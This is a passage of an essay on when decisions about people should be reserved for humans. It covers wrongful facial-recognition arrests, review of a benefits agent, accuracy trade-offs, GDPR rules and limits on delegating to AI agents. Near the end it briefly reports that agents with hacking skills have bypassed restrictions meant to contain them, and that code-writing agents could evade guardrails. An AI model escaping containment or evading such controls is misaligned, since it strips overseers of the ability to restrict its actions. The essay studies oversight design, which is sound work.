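In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They wrongly accused him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. His was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States that began with a faulty facial recognition match.

Several people had been formally involved. An examiner at the state police ran a blurry still from the shop's security video through the software and passed on Williams's old driving-licence photo. She warned in her report that the match was only a lead, not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put the photo in a six-photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who picked Williams out. But she had seen the thief only in the same video. During questioning, Williams held the still beside his own face, and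 the detectives could see that the match was wrong.

These people had more time than the court staff in Los Angeles, and the detective had full authority to ignore the match. But he lacked independent information, because each check relied on the same poor image. Another reviewer would have helped only by looking for something new, such as where Williams had been that day. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams accordingly bars police there from arresting someone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows from one.

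Green recounts that once the arrest became public, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. On national television, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had himself put the system's error rate at 96%.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, blaming the human protects the system and those who built or bought it.

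The Detroit case fits this only partly. The detective could have investigated properly, and it was fair to blame him for not doing so. But it was unfair to blame only him, since the chief and the companies had chosen to rely on a tool that was nearly always wrong.

Suppose a city officer had to approve 80 files a day that an AI agent had processed. If a man lost his home because the agent had misread his file, the city could point to her signature. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and so creates an illusion of control. The dignity argument also applies to the officer, because a city that employs her mainly to have someone to blame is using her merely as a means, and she could hardly consent to that if she understood it.

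The illusion that an officer made the decision also harms claimants. Someone who complains that a machine stopped his payments will be told that an officer did. A decision that an officer merely rubber-stamps still falls under Article 22, but a hurried officer does read part of each file, so a claimant would struggle to prove that the officer had no real influence.

### Token review or full review?

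If officers spend six minutes on each of the 10,000 files, review takes 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job, but claimants get a signature from someone who has not considered their cases properly and may miss the agent's mistakes. If officers spend an hour on each file, they can take responsibility for what they sign, but the city needs about six of them and gives up much of what it gained from automation. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that with enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own, nobody would need the automation, because the reviewers could decide the cases themselves.

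Clyde overstates this, because checking can be quicker than deciding from scratch, as it was for the law students. But they saved only a quarter of their time, far less than is needed to cut an hour to six minutes.

The city could save much more by reviewing only the decisions that hurt someone. If the agent proposed to stop payments in 2,000 cases and approved the rest, spending an hour on each stoppage would take 2,000 hours, or the work of little more than one full-time officer. The dilemma is therefore fairly mild for a benefits office, but it remains severe for the court in Los Angeles, where nearly every decision goes against a debtor and spending an hour on each request would take about 18 full-time staff.

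Another way to reduce officers' work is to send them only the cases where the agent is unsure. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and that systems differ in how well they flag their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same level of reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Reviewing only the unsure cases is a sensible way to reduce errors, but a claimant whose case the agent was sure about would lose her income without any officer having looked at her file.

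### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers might be less swayed by an AI if they had to decide before seeing its advice, which Green considers one of the more promising ideas. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's advice and could revise their answers. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a key threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake, but 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Deciding first evidently does not eliminate automation bias, though the experts usually kept to their own view.

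This approach also best protects the claimant's dignity, because an officer who has reached her own conclusion about a case has clearly considered it. However, she still has to do all the work she did before the city bought the agent.

Review could still help the city if the officer and the agent made different mistakes. If the officer were wrong on 8% of claims and the agent on 3%, and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 1,050 of the 10,000 claims and both be wrong on only 24. A senior officer could then study the disagreements. She would need to settle more than about three-quarters of them correctly to improve on the agent working alone. In practice the errors would overlap more, because some files are confusing to everyone.

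### Planting mistakes

Airports test the people who screen luggage by projecting images of fake weapons onto real bags. The city could likewise slip invented files with known errors into the officers' work. If the officers approved most of these files, the city would know that their review was a formality. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU should require tests of human oversight. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

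Planted errors would reveal much more than override rates do, and they might keep officers alert. But they measure only whether officers catch mistakes. An officer could pass every test by checking for mismatched birth dates, without ever considering what losing this income would do to the claimant. The tests might even make her less likely to consider this, because she has little reason to care about a claimant who may not exist.

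### Review only on appeal

The cheapest option is to let the agent decide and have officers handle only the appeals. This makes good use of officers because people who appeal often bring information the agent lacked, as the claimant did when she pointed out that the report was not hers. That information gives officers an advantage over the agent, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that human involvement helps most when the human performs better than the AI.

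Human review also depends on people coming forward. Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. In the Los Angeles court, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, although they risk losing part of their wages. If disabled claimants were as unlikely to appeal, officers would hear from 120 of the 2,000 people whose payments stopped, and no human would have considered the other 1,880 cases.

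## What does a human decision cost when machines are more accurate?

If the city didn't want to leave those 1,880 people to the agent, its officers could decide claims from the start. But officers make more mistakes than the agent, and the outcome objection is that some people would then get a wrong decision only because the city wanted a human to make it.

### Who bears the extra errors?

If officers decide all 10,000 claims, they get 8% of them wrong, or 800 a year. The agent alone makes 300 errors. The city could also divide the work, so that the agent approves the 8,000 claims it considers valid and officers decide the 2,000 it would refuse. At the same error rates:

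errors = 8,000 × 3% + 2,000 × 8% = 240 + 160 = 400

These totals mix two kinds of mistake. The city can stop paying someone who still qualifies, or keep paying someone who doesn't. If the agent is wrong about 3% of its refusals and 3% of its approvals, it wrongly stops 60 people's payments and wrongly continues 240. That means 7,820 people really qualify. Suppose officers are wrong about 8% of those who qualify and 8% of those who don't, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the agent's:

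| Who decides | Payments wrongly stopped | Payments wrongly continued | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide everything | 626 | 174 | 800 |
| Agent decides everything | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Agent approves, officers decide the rest | 5 | 395 | 400 |

If officers decide every case, 566 more people a year lose an income they are entitled to. For someone who qualifies, the risk of losing it rises from under 1% to 8%. Each of these people had a good reason to prefer the agent before anyone knew whose case would be decided wrongly.

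The dignity of the 566 counts too, and part of taking someone seriously is taking care to get her case right. A defender of non-delegable decisions can say that an officer at least considered each of them as a person. But a doctor does not show his patient more respect by relying on his own eyes, to make the diagnosis personal, when he knows that a scan would probably catch a tumour. The outcome objection can therefore appeal to respect as well as results, since one of the 566 could say that the city showed her too little respect when it chose the less reliable method.

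This complaint mostly doesn't apply to the divided system. An officer who sees only the agent's refusals can overturn them but can't stop payments that the agent would have continued. Someone who qualifies therefore loses her income only if the agent and the officer both make a mistake. However, 155 more people keep payments they don't qualify for, at the expense of taxpayers, or of other claimants if the budget is fixed.

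Five is too low, since in practice officers would repeat some of the agent's mistakes. But even if they repeated half of them, they would wrongly stop 30 people's payments instead of 60. A bigger worry is that officers might defer to the agent, because they would know it had marked every file they received for refusal. The city could hide which files the agent had marked by mixing in some that it would have approved.

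### How large are the gaps in practice?

Woods recounts in *Robophobia* that Paul Meehl campaigned in the 1950s for doctors to predict patients' behaviour from statistical tables instead of intuition. Later reviews of many studies supported Meehl, but most doctors kept trusting their intuition.

Machines now look much more accurate than physicians at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. On 304 very hard simulated cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use textbooks and web searches. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

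Hospitals usually send the hardest cases to specialists or teams, as TechCrunch pointed out, so generalists were a fairly weak comparison. The simulation also did not show how patients would fare, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Still, a 33-point gap on ordinary emergencies is much larger than the five points in the benefits case. The gap does little to weaken the dignity argument as Tasioulas presents it, since he already treats diagnosis as mainly a matter of accuracy, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to reserve diagnosis for doctors.

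Bail is closer to the decisions that concern proponents of the dignity argument. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York arrest records to estimate what would happen if judges released defendants according to a program's forecasts. They calculated that crime by released defendants could fall by up to about 25% with no more people in jail, or that the number in jail could fall by about 42% with no more crime. These figures come from a simulation. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers inferred it from the decisions of more lenient judges.

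Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, deliberately gave up accuracy in its search for dangerous water pipes. The city had used a machine-learning tool to choose where to dig, but in 2018 it gave in to community pressure and let people choose instead. They found defective pipes far less often. Residents may have had good reasons to want every street treated alike. But when crews dig up sound pipes, families with defective ones wait longer, and some of those families may have joined the campaign against the tool.

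Machines can also be much worse than people. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan used from 2013 to 2015 to find fraudulent unemployment claims. It accused people of fraud in 40,195 claims, and about 85% of the accusations were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% were false, which is still terrible. The penalties raised the agency's revenue from $3 million to $69 million, so the agency had little financial reason to look for errors. The outcome objection applies only where someone has honestly measured the difference in accuracy between machines and people, and the institution that buys a machine may not want to measure it.

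### Are people prejudiced against machines?

Woods thinks we demand far too much of machines, and calls this bias robophobia. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the governor stopped the company's tests. Human drivers were involved in crashes that killed 1,010 people in the state that year, and the governor announced no change of policy in response. Woods accepts that algorithms can make discrimination worse, but he objects that people ask whether a machine has flaws instead of whether it does better than whoever does the job now.

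One of his comparisons is weaker than it looks because it doesn't account for road type. Tesla reported a crash every 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance features on, while the average American car crashed every 492,000 miles. Drivers use those features mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone.

The charge of prejudice is fair against people who say they want safety and then reject the safer option. It is less fair against someone who openly accepts a few more errors so that a person will decide, much as voters elect mayors even though an examination might select better administrators. Calling this a bias assumes that only results matter, which is the point in dispute. Woods's argument does give defenders of human decisions a reason to say how many errors they would accept. If someone's answer rises every time machines improve, it is reasonable to suspect prejudice.

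### A duty to automate

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further than Woods. She finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most strongly when the stakes are highest, since that is when mistakes do the most harm. She proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. In some cases the law would forbid humans to intervene.

She takes her precedent from aviation, where airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She also wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on six points: how well they perform now, how many people they can serve, how easily we can understand them, how easily we can trace their failures, how fast they improve, and who is liable.

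The dignity argument doesn't apply to an autopilot, which holds an altitude and decides nothing about any passenger. Nor does it apply to another of Lobel's examples, software that clears the criminal records of people already legally entitled to have them cleared. Her proposal matters more for criminal justice and hiring, where a machine's decision can go against someone. None of her six points addresses whether anyone answers to that person, though those on liability and explanation come close.

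The benefits case raises a different problem for Lobel's duty. The agent makes 300 errors and the divided system makes 400, so the agent appears to perform better and the city would have to dismiss its officers. But the agent wrongly stops 60 people's payments, while the divided system stops about five. If the city thinks that taking away a disabled person's income is more than about three times as bad as an overpayment, the divided system performs better. Lobel could accept this, since she compares performance by the outcomes people want. But someone would then have to decide how much worse one mistake is than another, which can't be worked out from accuracy figures.

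### Huq's four tests

Huq asks whether any of four reasons could justify a general right to a human decision. The first is accuracy, but he replies that machines are often more accurate than people, at least at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic-violence cases which estimated that the share of released defendants who reoffend could fall from 20% to 10% if a program decided whom to release. He adds that nobody has a right to an infallible decision. Some innocent people go to prison even when guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, so the state owes each of us a process with an acceptable error rate.

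The next reason Huq considers is that people have an interest in taking part. American defendants may represent themselves in court even if they do worse than a lawyer would, which suggests that participation matters whatever its results. Huq is not persuaded, because courts impose strict formalities on self-representation, and he thinks the underlying right is to choose who speaks for you. He also points out that a hearing can humiliate someone by exposing her failings to a powerful stranger.

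People also want to give reasons that could change the outcome, and this is harder for Huq to answer. An automated background check mistakenly flagged Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. She got help only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that any appeal open to her is also open to people the machine rightly refused, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors. Officials can't easily tell the two groups apart, and better-off people may be more likely to appeal.

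In the benefits case, if all 2,000 people whom the agent refused asked an officer to decide, about 55 people like Catherine, who were wrongly refused, would keep their income. So would about 155 people like Elizabeth, who were not entitled to it. That is roughly three undeserved payments for each person rescued, whereas William Blackstone would have let ten guilty people go free to save one innocent person. The appeals therefore seem worth having, even though they raise the total number of errors. Bail is different, because a mistaken release may lead to a violent crime against someone who had no say in the decision.

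Huq's best evidence that human discretion can make things worse comes from federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, almost doubling in some districts, and some studies found wider racial gaps. He concedes that whether a difference between two sentences is a flaw depends on what punishment is for. But a racial gap between otherwise similar offenders is hard to defend on any theory of punishment.

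The third possible reason concerns how the state decides, whatever the outcome. He responds to the complaint about statistical judgment by pointing out that humans generalise too. He answers the demand for reasons by saying that engineers and officials supply them in advance, when they choose the system's data and aims. Those reasons justify the system as a whole but not the decision about one claimant.

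The last reason is that human decisions can benefit society as a whole. They slow the state down, which may be valuable when the state is killing people with drones. They can also keep officials alert, limit the power of large institutions and let the law develop. Huq takes several of these concerns seriously, but he doubts that individuals separately using a right in their own cases could do much about them.

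He therefore prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The machine must not rely on flawed data, must meet industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. The Psyche essay adds that auditors or an ombudsman should enforce this right, because individual lawsuits give a distorted picture of how a system performs. An auditor with enforcement powers could have stopped MiDAS long before it made 40,000 accusations.

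Audits would help the claimant less. If the agent has confused her with another patient, an audit might eventually correct the problem for everybody, but she needs the money this month. A city could offer both audits and appeals.

Huq's conclusion is also narrower than his argument may suggest, because he thinks machines are not suited, at least for now, to decisions with an ethical element, including many that courts make. In his view, a machine might forecast whether an offender will commit another crime, but not decide how much punishment the offender deserves.

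### Decisions without an agreed answer

Tasioulas argued that some decisions have no single best answer, and nobody can calculate an error rate for those. For example, when a judge chooses which of two loving parents a child will live with, the family may still not know ten years later whether the judge chose well.

Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes an attempt to sort such cases into three kinds. Some involve new facts that the law did not anticipate. In others, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard is too imprecise to determine whether they meet it. The rest require a judge to weigh values that have no common measure. Alston and Lehr argue that in all three kinds, judges have to deal directly with values that people still dispute.

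Accuracy in sentencing is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared three AI models with 123 retired judges on two invented cases of rape and violence, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models came closer to that average than the judges did, which the paper takes as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately.

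A program can come closer to the judges' average sentence than any of the judges without making better decisions. If three judges give 4, 6 and 11 years, the average is 7, and a program that always answers 7 will match it exactly. But the judge who gave four years may have noticed something that the others missed. The study does show that the models were more consistent, which matters even without a correct answer, because it is unfair for a man to serve five extra years just because his case happened to go to a different judge.

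Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether a model judges as people do. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The researchers had varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges. GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, much as law students had been. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to act more like the judges, but none worked.

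*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a lightly edited summary written by the AI model Claude, treats the result as evidence against AI judges. It suggests that if experienced judges are better than students, their departures from strict rules may be part of good judging. That is possible, but the experiment can't show it. A judge who is kinder to a likeable defendant may be showing mercy or favouritism, and an unlikeable defendant would have reason to call it favouritism.

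AI models did better on a more technical question. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described an experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes. Posner still wants people to decide close cases, saying "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This preference has little to do with accuracy, since a coin flip is equally accurate whether a human or a machine does it.

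Even where a model's answer can be checked against a court's ruling, the model can match the ruling for poor reasons. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to analyse free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model reproduced the structure of the court's reasoning, but its correct predictions mostly came from following the most common outcome rather than from sound legal analysis. If a court finds a violation in most cases, a program that always predicts a violation will look fairly accurate, but it will fail the applicants whose cases are unusual.

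### Do machines answer the same question?

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi argue that machines and people decide different things, so they object to comparing the two. A program needs data it can process, so it tends to give weight to what people can count and neglect the rest, as university rankings do when they reduce a law school to one number. Solove and Matsumi are replying to what they call the "Awful Human Argument," which holds that machines should take over because people decide badly.

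This objection was stronger when machines produced scores from a few dozen variables, but the benefits agent can read a claimant's letter and her doctor's notes. And legislators had already reduced disability to a distance of 50 metres before the city bought any software.

But the point still applies to the way the city measures errors. Auditors can check walking distances and savings, but they don't record whether it was decent to stop a sick woman's money just before Christmas. Suppose some officers quietly left such payments running until January. An auditor who applied the rule would record each delay as an error, so a few of the officers' 800 errors may be acts of kindness. Officers shouldn't ignore the law whenever they feel sorry for someone, but the city should read a sample of the files they got "wrong" before it concludes that they are worse at the job. If many of those files involve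 such delays, the city may want to change the rule.

### At what gap does each version give way?

If humans err five percentage points more often than machines, leaving decisions to humans adds one error for every 20 decisions. A one-point gap adds one error for every 100 decisions, and the 33-point gap in Microsoft's emergency cases adds one for every three.

The absolute ban applies however much more accurate the agent is. Someone who defends it for disability benefits must accept the 566 extra people who lose their income, and would have to accept thousands if the agent were perfect and the officers much worse. The ban is most plausible where no one can measure a difference in accuracy, as in deciding custody between two good parents or how much punishment a crime deserves. Even there, it has a drawback if human judges treat similar people very differently.

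If the need for a human decision is a strong reason but not an absolute one, a large enough gap in accuracy must outweigh it. When officers decide everything, one more person wrongly loses her income for about every 18 decisions. That seems too many, especially since most of those 18 decisions are approvals, which few people need a human to make. There is no exact limit, but a defender of human decisions could perhaps ask people who live on the money to accept at most one extra wrongful stoppage per 100 decisions. When Bigman and Gray's participants chose between a doctor and a computer, most had switched to the computer by the time the gap reached 20 points.

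Higher stakes, such as a prison sentence, give a defendant a stronger claim to have a person decide, but they also make a mistake worse, as Lobel would point out. If a machine were clearly better at finding out whether a defendant committed the offence, someone facing thirty years in prison would have more reason to want the machine than someone facing a fine.

The moderate version does much better if it reserves only refusals for humans. Because officers in the divided system can't add wrongful stoppages, claimants as a group do no worse than under the agent alone, however much less accurate the officers are. If officers were wrong 30% of the time, they would wrongly stop about 18 people's payments, compared with the agent's 60, but wrongly continue about 580. The reason for having a human would then be outweighed once the city could no longer afford the overpayments. Reserving only refusals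 works for benefits and for insurers' decisions about treatment, where the main cost of a mistaken approval is usually money, but not for bail.

A waivable right to a human decision can be defended at almost any gap in accuracy, because the person who chooses a human takes most of the risk herself. The city would have to tell her that, if she qualifies, an officer is about ten times as likely as the agent to stop her payments by mistake. Many people would then choose the agent, and those who didn't would know the risk they were taking. Lobel's right to demand AI fits well with a waivable right, but a ban on human involvement would take the choice away. The right is harder to defend when the risk falls on others, such as a child whose parents prefer a doctor who is less accurate than the machine.

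The timing of the choice also matters. If a claimant may ask for an officer after the agent has refused her, she gets a second chance, which protects her from the agent's mistakes. But the probability that someone who doesn't qualify will keep her payments also rises, from about 11% to 18%. If she must choose before either has seen her file, nobody gets a second chance, and a claimant who chose the officer out of principle can only appeal if he gets it wrong.

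## What may an AI agent decide on its own?

Offering claimants a choice between the agent and an officer assumes everyone knows which act is the decision. When an officer refuses a claim, she reads the file and signs the refusal, and her signature is the decision. An agent makes a long series of small choices about which records to seek, whom to contact and when to stop looking. Most of these look like clerical work, so a city that wants a human to make the decision might assign that person the wrong step.

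### Where the agent settles a claim

In the benefits case, the agent might reassess the claimant in eight steps:

1. It picks her file for reassessment.
2. It asks a hospital for her records.
3. It adds a specialist's report from March to her file.
4. It concludes that it has enough evidence.
5. It finds in the report that she can walk 200 metres.
6. It applies the 50-metre limit.
7. It tells the payment system to stop her money.
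8. It writes the letter.

The agent in effect settles the claim when it concludes that it has enough evidence, although applying the limit looks most like a decision and stopping the money does the harm. Suppose again that the March report belongs to another patient with the same name. The agent could have discovered this by telephoning the claimant or writing to her doctor, but once it concludes that it has enough evidence, nothing it does afterwards is likely to reveal the mistake. More generally, a step settles someone's position if a different choice there would have changed the result and no later step is likely to correct it.

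If the agent's mistakes were spread evenly across the eight steps, an overall error rate of 3% would mean each step went wrong in about one claim in 260. An officer who checked one step perfectly would catch about an eighth of the mistakes. If the city asks her to approve only the order to stop payments, she will see 200 metres in the report and 50 in the rule, and will have no reason to object.

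In recruitment, applicants may be turned down without anyone deciding to reject them. An employer's agent might rank 200 applications and send the best 20 to a manager, who chooses from those and never considers the other 180. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, employers did not realise they were doing so.

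The chain is harder to follow when it runs through several agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking about them. If one agent passes a task to a second, which passes part of it to a third, each may accept an instruction that breaks no rule, and a misunderstanding can reach the last agent uncorrected. The city's agent might ask a contractor's agent for the claimant's latest mobility assessment, and the contractor's agent might ask the hospital's for the latest report under her name. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are technically safe but ambiguous. That could well have caught the mix-up, but it would not settle which of the three agents had decided her claim.

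### Which step does the law count?

If the agent carries out every step, Article 22 of the GDPR applies because no human takes part, and no one has to identify the crucial step. Identifying that step becomes necessary, and difficult, when the city adds an officer at the end of the process. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that, under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself be the decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it.

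Suppose the agent reports in 1,000 files that the claimant can walk more than 50 metres, and officers stop payments in 970 of them. By the same reasoning, the agent's finding is probably the decision. A court might disagree, because SCHUFA produced a prediction about a borrower, whereas the agent only took a figure from a doctor's report. The ruling would be even harder to apply to the agent's choice not to look for more evidence, because that choice produces no score or finding for an officer to draw on. The claimant would do better to use her right to an explanation of the procedure the city actually applied. This should cover which records the agent consulted, if the city kept a log.

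Regulators began to address agents directly in 2026. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), explains that an agent can automate a good deal without making a decision under Article 22. For example, it might choose news items for employees based on their declared interests. Under the guide, a decision falls within Article 22 only if it can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The guide's section on automated decisions does not mention SCHUFA, but Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* interprets the guide as a warning to assess actions that affect people indirectly or through later processes. Such actions would include an agent's choice to stop looking for evidence.

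The ICO expects agents to lead to more automated decisions, and it holds organisations responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The ICO's *What is ADM* keeps the familiar test of a significant, solely automated decision, but Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* reports that the regulator proposes a broad meaning for "decision". The claimant needs a broad meaning because the test protects her only if the city applies it to the whole chain of steps. If the city applied it to each step separately, it could say that neither asking a hospital for records nor filing a report is significant.

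More guidance is on the way, since ICO (2026) lists agents among its subjects for 2026/27. Ireland's regulator issued its *DPC statement on AI agents* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) on 4 December, but the statement covers model training and agents' access to private messages, not automated decisions.

### Should nobody build fully autonomous agents?

One response to these difficulties is to stop building the most independent systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next two levels, the model chooses between paths a programmer has laid out, or picks a tool and decides how to use it. A "multi-step agent" also decides which available actions to take, in what order, and when to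 stop. A "fully autonomous" agent can write and run new code beyond the limits its developers set.

Mitchell and colleagues compare the benefits and risks of these levels under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and equity. They accept that more autonomy can make agents more useful, but conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control. Safety concerns them most, because an agent that writes its own code might bypass the guardrails people have built. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy that would justify such risks.

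Dignity is not among the 14 values, and the proposed ban fits the dignity argument badly. The benefits agent is only a multi-step agent because the city decides which actions it can take, so the ban would not cover it, even though it decides 10,000 people's claims a year. The ban would cover an agent that makes no decisions about people, such as one that writes its own programs to sort photographs of galaxies.

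Agents that write code have also become common since the paper appeared. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models write more than 90% of the code the company adopts. Most such agents work within limits people have set, so they are not necessarily fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense, but the distinction is harder to maintain than it was in early 2025.

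Someone who cares about dignity could still support the ban as a precaution. A rule that no agent may stop a disabled person's income is useless if the agent can write a program that evades it. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents with strong hacking skills have already bypassed restrictions meant to contain them. This is a good reason to keep such agents away from payment systems, courts and hospitals, but not to stop astronomers from using them.

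There is also a case for a list of forbidden decisions that does not mention dignity. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should expect to do better by letting an agent choose for her. In one of their examples, two situations are equally likely, and choosing the option that suits the real situation pays 1 while the other costs 1. The person has no idea which situation she is in:

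value of choosing herself = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The agent is 80% confident of the truth in one situation and 90% confident in the other, so it picks the right option in both:

value of delegating = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

A person should delegate a particular choice to an AI agent if the agent wants the same result she does, even if they disagree about much else. People similarly use financial advisers whose fees they resent. But Herrmann and colleagues prove that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement in values, because even a modest disagreement would lead the agent to choose badly in some of them.

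The proof assumes that both the person and the agent maximise expected utility, which real people and AI systems often do not. It also depends only on results. It can give a city a reason not to hand over every decision, but if an agent shared the city's aims and sentenced offenders better than any judge, the same calculation would favour letting it pass sentence. Anyone who wants to keep sentencing on the list even then needs the dignity argument or something like it.

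Administrative law offers a model for writing such a list. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI systems with government agencies, which often know more than the legislators who create them and may drift from their purpose. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. Courts that cannot judge an agency's expertise can still require it to consider the evidence and give its true reasons. Caputo, who is writing about using AI to regulate AI, suggests marking some areas as non-delegable. A city council could use this method by authorising its agent to apply the medical test and requiring a new vote before the agent did anything else to claimants.

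Because agents work in small steps, the list of non-delegable decisions should name results. If the rule is "no agent may decide a claim", people can argue about which step is the decision. "No one's income stops until an officer has approved it" is much clearer, and it also covers an agent with a different task, such as recovering overpayments, that tries to do it by stopping payments. The city could enforce the rule by having its payment system reject any order to stop payments that lacks an officer's authorisation. The officer would still need to see where the evidence came from and what the agent had left out.

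### What belongs on the list?

Writers have suggested several criteria for reserving a decision for humans: whether the loss is irreversible, whether an authority is using coercion, whether the decision-maker has discretion, whether somebody already has a duty of care towards the person affected, and what that person wants. The table applies each criterion to five cases.

| Criterion | Parking fine | Job rejection | Benefit cut | Prison sentence | Withdrawal of life support |
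|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Coercion | Mild | No | Partly | Yes | Usually no |
| Discretion | Little | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Existing duty of care | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| The person's wish | She can say | She can say | She can say | He can say | She often cannot say |

Irreversibility sorts these cases fairly well, but it cannot be the only test. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an email as irreversible, yet a human doesn't need to approve every email. Requiring the loss to be grave as well would exclude emails but not airbags, which can break a driver's arm and which no human could trigger in time. People accept airbags partly because deploying one involves no judgment about the driver.

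Coercion explains why prison seems special, since a state that locks someone up owes that person a justification that an employer does not owe an unsuccessful applicant. But a parking fine is coercive too, and few drivers mind if a camera issues it. Coercion also doesn't cover decisions to withdraw life support, because doctors who withdraw treatment are usually not forcing anything on the patient. The benefit cut is in between, because the city is withdrawing help rather than using force, but the claimant can't refuse the cut or take her claim to another city.

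German administrative law already uses discretion as a criterion. This criterion would reserve the job rejection for a human but not the benefit cut, although losing a disability income usually does more damage than missing one job. Legislators can also remove discretion. If parliament fixed the sentence for every burglary at ten years, judges would have no discretion in sentencing burglars, and the criterion would allow a machine to do it, which would not reassure most people who object to machine judges.

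A duty of care fits the dignity argument best because it identifies who has failed the person. Susienka relies on such duties to argue for a human decision where someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life and liberty. A doctor who has treated a woman for six weeks owes it to her to think about whether to end that treatment. The manager with 200 applications owes each stranger very little, but owes more to an internal candidate she has supervised for ten years. What the claimant is owed depends on whether she has a caseworker. The drawback is that institutions could avoid the duty by keeping staff from getting to know the people their decisions affect.

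Basing the rule on the wishes of the person affected supports an opt-out rather than a ban. An opt-out does not suit sentencing, because a defendant would choose whichever judge, human or AI, he expected to be more lenient, and his victim also has an interest in the sentence. A patient on life support may be unconscious and unable to opt out. Some participants in the Singapore workshops were willing to let an AI agent speak for them in that case, but reporting a patient's wishes is different from deciding to act on them.

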